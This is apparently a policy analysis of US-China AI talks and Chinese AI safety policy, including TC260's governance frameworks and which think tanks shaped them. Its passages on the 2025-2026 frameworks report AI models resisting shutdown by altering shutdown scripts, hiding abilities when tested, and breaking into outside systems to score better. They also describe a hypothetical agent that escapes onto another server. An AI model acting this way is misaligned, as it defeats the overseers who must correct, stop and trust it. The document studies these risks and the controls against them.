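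If the agent in the invented case came from an American laboratory and entered a Chinese hospital, Bessent's staff might send the warning, but they would need CAISI or the company to explain what the agent was doing. He Lifeng's trade officials might receive it, but they would have to ask the internet regulator or a security ministry to find the agent, and those agencies might not want to tell Americans what they found. The Asia Society paper warns that the formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. It expects that research institutes linked to state security could take part where frontier AI touches on cyber operations or intelligence. CICIR is one such institute, though the paper does not name it, and Liu could help if he can explain the Americans' concerns to his own ministry.

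Carnegie Endowment (2026) agrees with Chris McGuire that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts. The Asia Society paper says the talks sorely lacked technical expertise, and that the channel did not outlast the change of American government mainly because generalists from the White House and State Department staffed it. It concludes that when leaders endorse a dialogue without agencies able to carry it out, they get "a channel, not a process". The two accounts disagree about the American delegation, though both could be partly right if the technical experts attended but did not run the talks.

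This explanation has limits, which the paper acknowledges by calling mistrust and competition fundamental. Governments can create an office quickly if they want one enough. Even a well-staffed office would not decide how much a country should reveal about its best models. With better institutions, governments would find it harder to blame a lack of progress on confusion, and it would be clearer how much of the problem was unwillingness.

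### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the next talks to lead the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not promise limits on AI development, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* (2026) pointed out. His list covers much of Xiao's second category but only the second of Liu's questions.

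On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department did what Xiao had advised against and further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Treasury, which leads the US side of the dialogue, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The presidents still met cordially, so new restrictions do not necessarily stop leaders from talking, though they may make technical agencies less willing to share anything.

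Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing Xinhua, reported that Xi used his remarks in Shenzhen to call for China and the United States to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions leave room for an incident channel, since an arrangement between two countries is not global regulation, but much less room for shared rules on when training must stop.

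The most notable result was the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent announced on 20 November. This would go well beyond the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons. So far, the main evidence for the agreement is Bessent's announcement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

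Bessent's wording also varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. Almost every navy would reject the first, because a human may be too slow to save the ship. The second is more realistic, but "major" is a matter of degree, so the two armed forces would need something like Liu's levels to know what it covered. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The CISS-Brookings teams had been playing through such scenarios for years and could share theirs with the governments.

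UDN reported that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no results are publicly known. Even a modest outcome would have been useful, such as a named office on each side and a short written list of the incidents each office must report.

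## How far the institutes' advice shows in Chinese policy

A Chinese policy can resemble an institute's advice even if the advice had no influence on it, because officials and researchers hear the same speeches and react to the same incidents. This section calls the influence of advice "supported", meaning likely, if the advice came before the policy, is specific enough to recognise in it and is the most obvious source of it. If the first two conditions hold but another source would explain the policy about equally well, the influence is "possible". Otherwise it is "not shown".

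By this test, it is possible but not established that CISS influenced the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear launches. CISS researchers proposed the idea before the two presidents endorsed it, but the American military had stated it even earlier.

The test covers only what the institutes publish. CICIR also privately sends research to government departments, so "not shown" does not mean CICIR had no influence.

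### Loss of control in the 2024 framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a good place to look for the institutes' influence. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024, so readers can compare versions to see roughly when each idea was added.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. It also warned that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

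Li Yan of CICIR gave her interview about loss of control a year after TC260's framework came out, so the interview cannot have been the source of the framework's warning. CICIR's known earlier writing was about other subjects. Its January 2024 forecast, published eight months before the framework, was about a few countries monopolising AI, and Li's own article on national security that year was about a state's capacity to protect itself. But CICIR researchers have written about AI since at least 2019, so an older article or a confidential paper may have raised the danger before TC260 did.

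The idea had reached the government by another route anyway, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control.

The evidence for CICIR's influence is slightly stronger for the framework's passage on export controls, but it does not show that CICIR shaped the passage. In January 2024 CICIR blamed American chip restrictions for endangering stability, and TC260 has listed such restrictions as a danger to the AI supply chain since the framework's first version. But TC260 wrote the framework to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the passage closely follows the initiative's wording, which condemned technological monopolies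 and "unilateral coercive measures". The initiative also used the phrase "intelligence gap" three months before CICIR did.

### What TC260 added in 2025

TC260 released the second version on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first and classified risks in more detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a project that posts a European standards expert to China. The second version also introduced a principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control".

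Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the countermeasures are for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for operators to have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures work only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not already copied itself elsewhere. They would have stopped the vaccine warehouse agent that a guard caught, but not the agent that kept running on another server.

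TC260 also went further on misuse. It warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents. One of its remedies is to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. That is sensible but incomplete, because a model that can search for documents may find material it was never trained on. TC260 also acknowledged that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. Its answer, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, amounted to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others.

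Here the government seems to have influenced an institute. CISS's December 2025 glossary took from this version its most dramatic scenario of loss of control and, apparently, its odd use of "loss of control" to describe terrorists' access to weapons knowledge.

### Agents in the 2026 version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, a day after Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of risks that omitted loss of control. The framework treats loss of control as a danger that has already begun to appear. Its preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and says people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control.

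A box in the text gives examples of models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 separately warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system to help it finish.

The countermeasures for agents are more practical than a stop button. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares them to how a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk actions. The operator cancels a retired agent's credentials and shuts down any of its processes that are still running.

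In the warehouse, these rules would give the agent access to the cooling controls but not to the thermometer readings, and would require a manager's approval to switch the cooling off overnight. They would help much less with the agent that makes thousands of harmless-looking adjustments an hour, because a manager who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them.

Several institutes had published related ideas before September 2026:

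- In January CAICT had described experiments in which models sabotaged shutdown scripts and behaved more safely during tests. The resemblance to TC260's box is close, but TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports and could have read about the same experiments elsewhere. CAICT's influence is possible.
- CISS's glossary had defined "behavioral loss of control" by agents, and TC260 now calls this a prominent risk. Three government bodies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents in a policy of May 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, and American agents broke into real companies' systems that summer. CISS's influence is possible too.
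- CICIR had argued in May that loss of control could cause security problems in five domains, from nuclear weapons to finance. TC260 instead sorts risks by whether they arise inside the technology, from its use or from its wider effects on society. CICIR's influence is not shown.

Xi Jinping is a more obvious source for the principle on loss of control than any of the institutes. TC260 lists the same four safeguards that he called for in July, in the same order: "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" (MIRI's translation). It also repeats his phrase about always keeping AI under human control. The last three safeguards date from an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

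TC260 also did not adopt some advice, including the method CAICT had used to rank loss of control fairly low. The 2026 framework grades AI by where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, much as the 2025 version did. An agent that books meeting rooms would therefore rank below the same agent running a province's power grid, even if it were equally likely to fail in both roles.

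This grading system also came before Liu Chong's proposal for graded responses to AI incidents, which he published two weeks after the third version. Liu may have been adapting a domestic method for use between governments. That would be useful work for a CICIR expert, but it would mean he was interpreting Chinese policy in this case rather than originating it.

### The people who write the framework

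The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work on all three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that TC260 organised to draft the third: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. According to OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in total. China's computer emergency response centre jointly released the second version, whose acknowledgements included Alibaba and Huawei.

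Xinhua does not mention CICIR, but it gives only a partial list. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a related draft guide to the secure use of AI and named 22 of the organisations that had written it. The 22 include two state banks, the data centres of several ministries, Huawei, Xiaomi and Alibaba's cloud company, but not CICIR or CISS.

That list includes the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western cybersecurity researchers have long described as an arm of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). If they are right, the ministry can have its own engineers help draft AI standards and does not need CICIR's foreign affairs specialists to do it. CICIR's closeness to the ministry would then matter less for technical rules than one might expect.

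The drafters' backgrounds also help explain what the framework covers. People who work in network security will think of stolen credentials, poisoned data and hidden back doors. They have less reason to think about how a general might misread a rival's AI accident, the second danger Li Yan named.

### Four more policies

The same test gives mostly negative results for four other policies.

| Policy | Closest earlier advice | More obvious source | Verdict |
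|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI emergency response, September 2025 | CISS-Brookings exercises on AI accidents, from 2019 | Politburo session of April 2025 | Not shown |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Li Yan's 2024 article on the state's capacity for security | Politburo session of April 2025 | Not shown |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | CICIR's 2024 call for norms on military AI | China's own arms control statements and the 2025 framework | Not shown |
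| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | Huang and Yao's plan for a Chinese-led coalition | Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | Possible, but from outside the institutes |

The emergency guidelines tell providers of generative AI services how to handle security incidents. CISS and Brookings had been rehearsing AI accidents for years, but their exercises dealt with two militaries trying to avoid a war, not with failures in commercial AI services. The Politburo had asked for an emergency response system five months before the guidelines came out. The institutes' proposals for reporting incidents, such as Li Qiang's in March 2026, came after the guidelines.

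The clause in the Cybersecurity Law has more legal weight than anything else in the table, but it is very general. It commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Li Yan wanted the state to become better at protecting security in AI, but the clause is too broad to tell whether it reflects her article. The clause contains nothing as specific as the power to suspend dangerous AI development, which Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) advocated around the same time.

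According to AI Safety in China, the white paper warns about AI combined with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but does not address other ways AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack computers. The CISS report on misuse by Xiao and colleagues covered those dangers in much more detail, but came out four months later. TC260 had already raised chemical weapons in September 2025. On military AI, China had told a United Nations conference in 2021 that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage, and had warned of strategic miscalculation. China made this statement well before CICIR's forecast but two years after the CISS-Brookings dialogue began, so CISS experts could have contributed to it.

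Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, governments signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre for industrial control security. The same week, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for international cooperation that covers data, computing power, open-source software and training.

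That plan looks much like the Chinese-led coalition that Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong recommended after ChatGPT appeared, which was also meant to share data and train specialists. But Huang and Yao worked at universities, and the government's 2023 initiative had already supported talks on an international AI institution under the United Nations. The organisation also differs from what CICIR recommended in May 2026, which was joint leadership by China and the United States. TC260 mentions the new organisation in its 2026 framework as a place to coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and hopes for a global framework with broad support.

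The institutes may have more influence on diplomacy, which is closer to their traditional work. Xiao Qian called for communication about AI incidents in May 2026, and the US-China incident channel followed in September. American experts also wanted something similar, so here too the institutes' influence is possible but unproven.

### The scientists' route to the leadership

Xi and the Politburo may be the most obvious source for much of this language, but somebody must have advised them. Singer and colleagues suggest that these advisers included the scientists and scholars behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

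The association has been traced to a small number of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, where the British and American governments announced their own AI safety institutes. Chinese experts could then point to a foreign model and argue that China needed a similar body to talk to the new institutes.

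Support grew in 2024. Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference in June welcomed the idea of a national institute, and in July the Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without explaining which risks it would cover. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes and websites, hoping to become the official one. The government avoided choosing between them by accepting a network of existing organisations, which appeared in Paris in February 2025.

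The association's members are universities, state-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry, including CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the best-known figures include Xue Lan, computer scientist Andrew Yao and CISS's founding chair, Fu. Singer and colleagues note that the association's website does not mention Fu, though she presented the association in public and seems to be closely connected to it. Because of her, CISS's influence is hard to separate from the association's. CICIR has no visible role in the association.

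At the Paris launch, the group circulated a proposal for countries to warn each other about AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later, the Politburo called for risk warning and emergency response. The group may have influenced that call, since its proposal came first and several of the people involved advise the government. This is only a possibility, because Chinese officials had built warning and emergency systems for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks long before anyone proposed them for AI.

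The English version of the Paris document calls for "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese version calls only for warnings. Setting a threshold would require someone to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable, a question Liu Chong was still asking in September 2026. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

Some of the policy on misuse may also have come from the scientists. The Paris document mentioned terrorists and transnational criminals a year before CISS's report on them. In July 2025 CAICT and other members of the network released safety commitments for Chinese companies. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported that these added the risks of frontier AI to an earlier list. TC260 adopted its principle on loss of control less than two months later. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI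 Lab, another member of the network, then called the change a "major leap" on the CAC's website.

In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Western scientists in London to sign a further statement. They warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). TC260's 2026 framework similarly says that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. But Anthropic had disclosed Mythos that same month and CISS had written about AI-assisted hacking in March, so officials did not need the scientists' statement to learn of the danger.

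Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 version, argues that much of the academic debate seems to have little effect on policy. It says the CAC has become reluctant to pass new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. If so, an idea would need support from the CAC or its standards experts to affect policy, regardless of who proposed it.

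### Whether China acts on these fears

Singer, Elmgren and Guest also wrote an article called *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Their Carnegie paper suggests that the answer differs for the experts and the leaders. They believe the people behind the association are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the leaders backed it mainly so that China could take part in international discussions. They think the leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

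The association's resources support the second judgment. As of mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test models. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. To get independent tests of Chinese models, a government would have had to fund something more like the British institute or pay the association's members to do the work.

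The framework is stronger evidence of concern. Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 writes it mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, even though it publishes an English translation. TC260 released the 2025 version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week. The framework also includes long instructions on how to cancel an agent's credentials, which officials would have little need for if they only wanted to impress foreigners.

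But the framework is not binding, and its text shows the government's priorities. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said that China placed equal emphasis on development and security, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 repeats that formula and calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence. It also wants regulators to let companies try new products in controlled settings where they can make and correct mistakes.

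Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre who works on the rules, has admitted that testing is incomplete. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang told state television China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The design is reasonable, but spot checks will find little if the tests do not exist yet.

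Sheehan and Singer's best answer to the complaint that the texts are not binding is that China tends to turn guidance into rules faster than the United States does. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these were in force by October 2025. But the standards Sheehan and Singer mention were about labelling AI-generated content. China's binding AI rules were already mainly meant to control information, so quick progress on labelling is weak evidence of how fast the government would act on a model that resists shutdown.

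Rules on agents will be a better test. The policy of May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and calls for users to keep the final decision. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. A mandatory standard could force companies to make changes they would rather avoid, such as dropping a convenient feature that needs too many permissions.

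On 4 November 2026, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others published a voluntary pledge to monitor their agents and cut them off if they behave abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They also pledged to make it easier for agents from different companies to work together. That would be convenient for users, but an agent that went wrong could then reach more systems.

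The Chinese government has therefore moved well beyond general statements about loss of control, mostly by telling companies how to manage agents. If a regulator made a company delay a profitable model for deceiving its testers, rather than for producing forbidden political content, it would be much clearer how far the leaders are willing to go.
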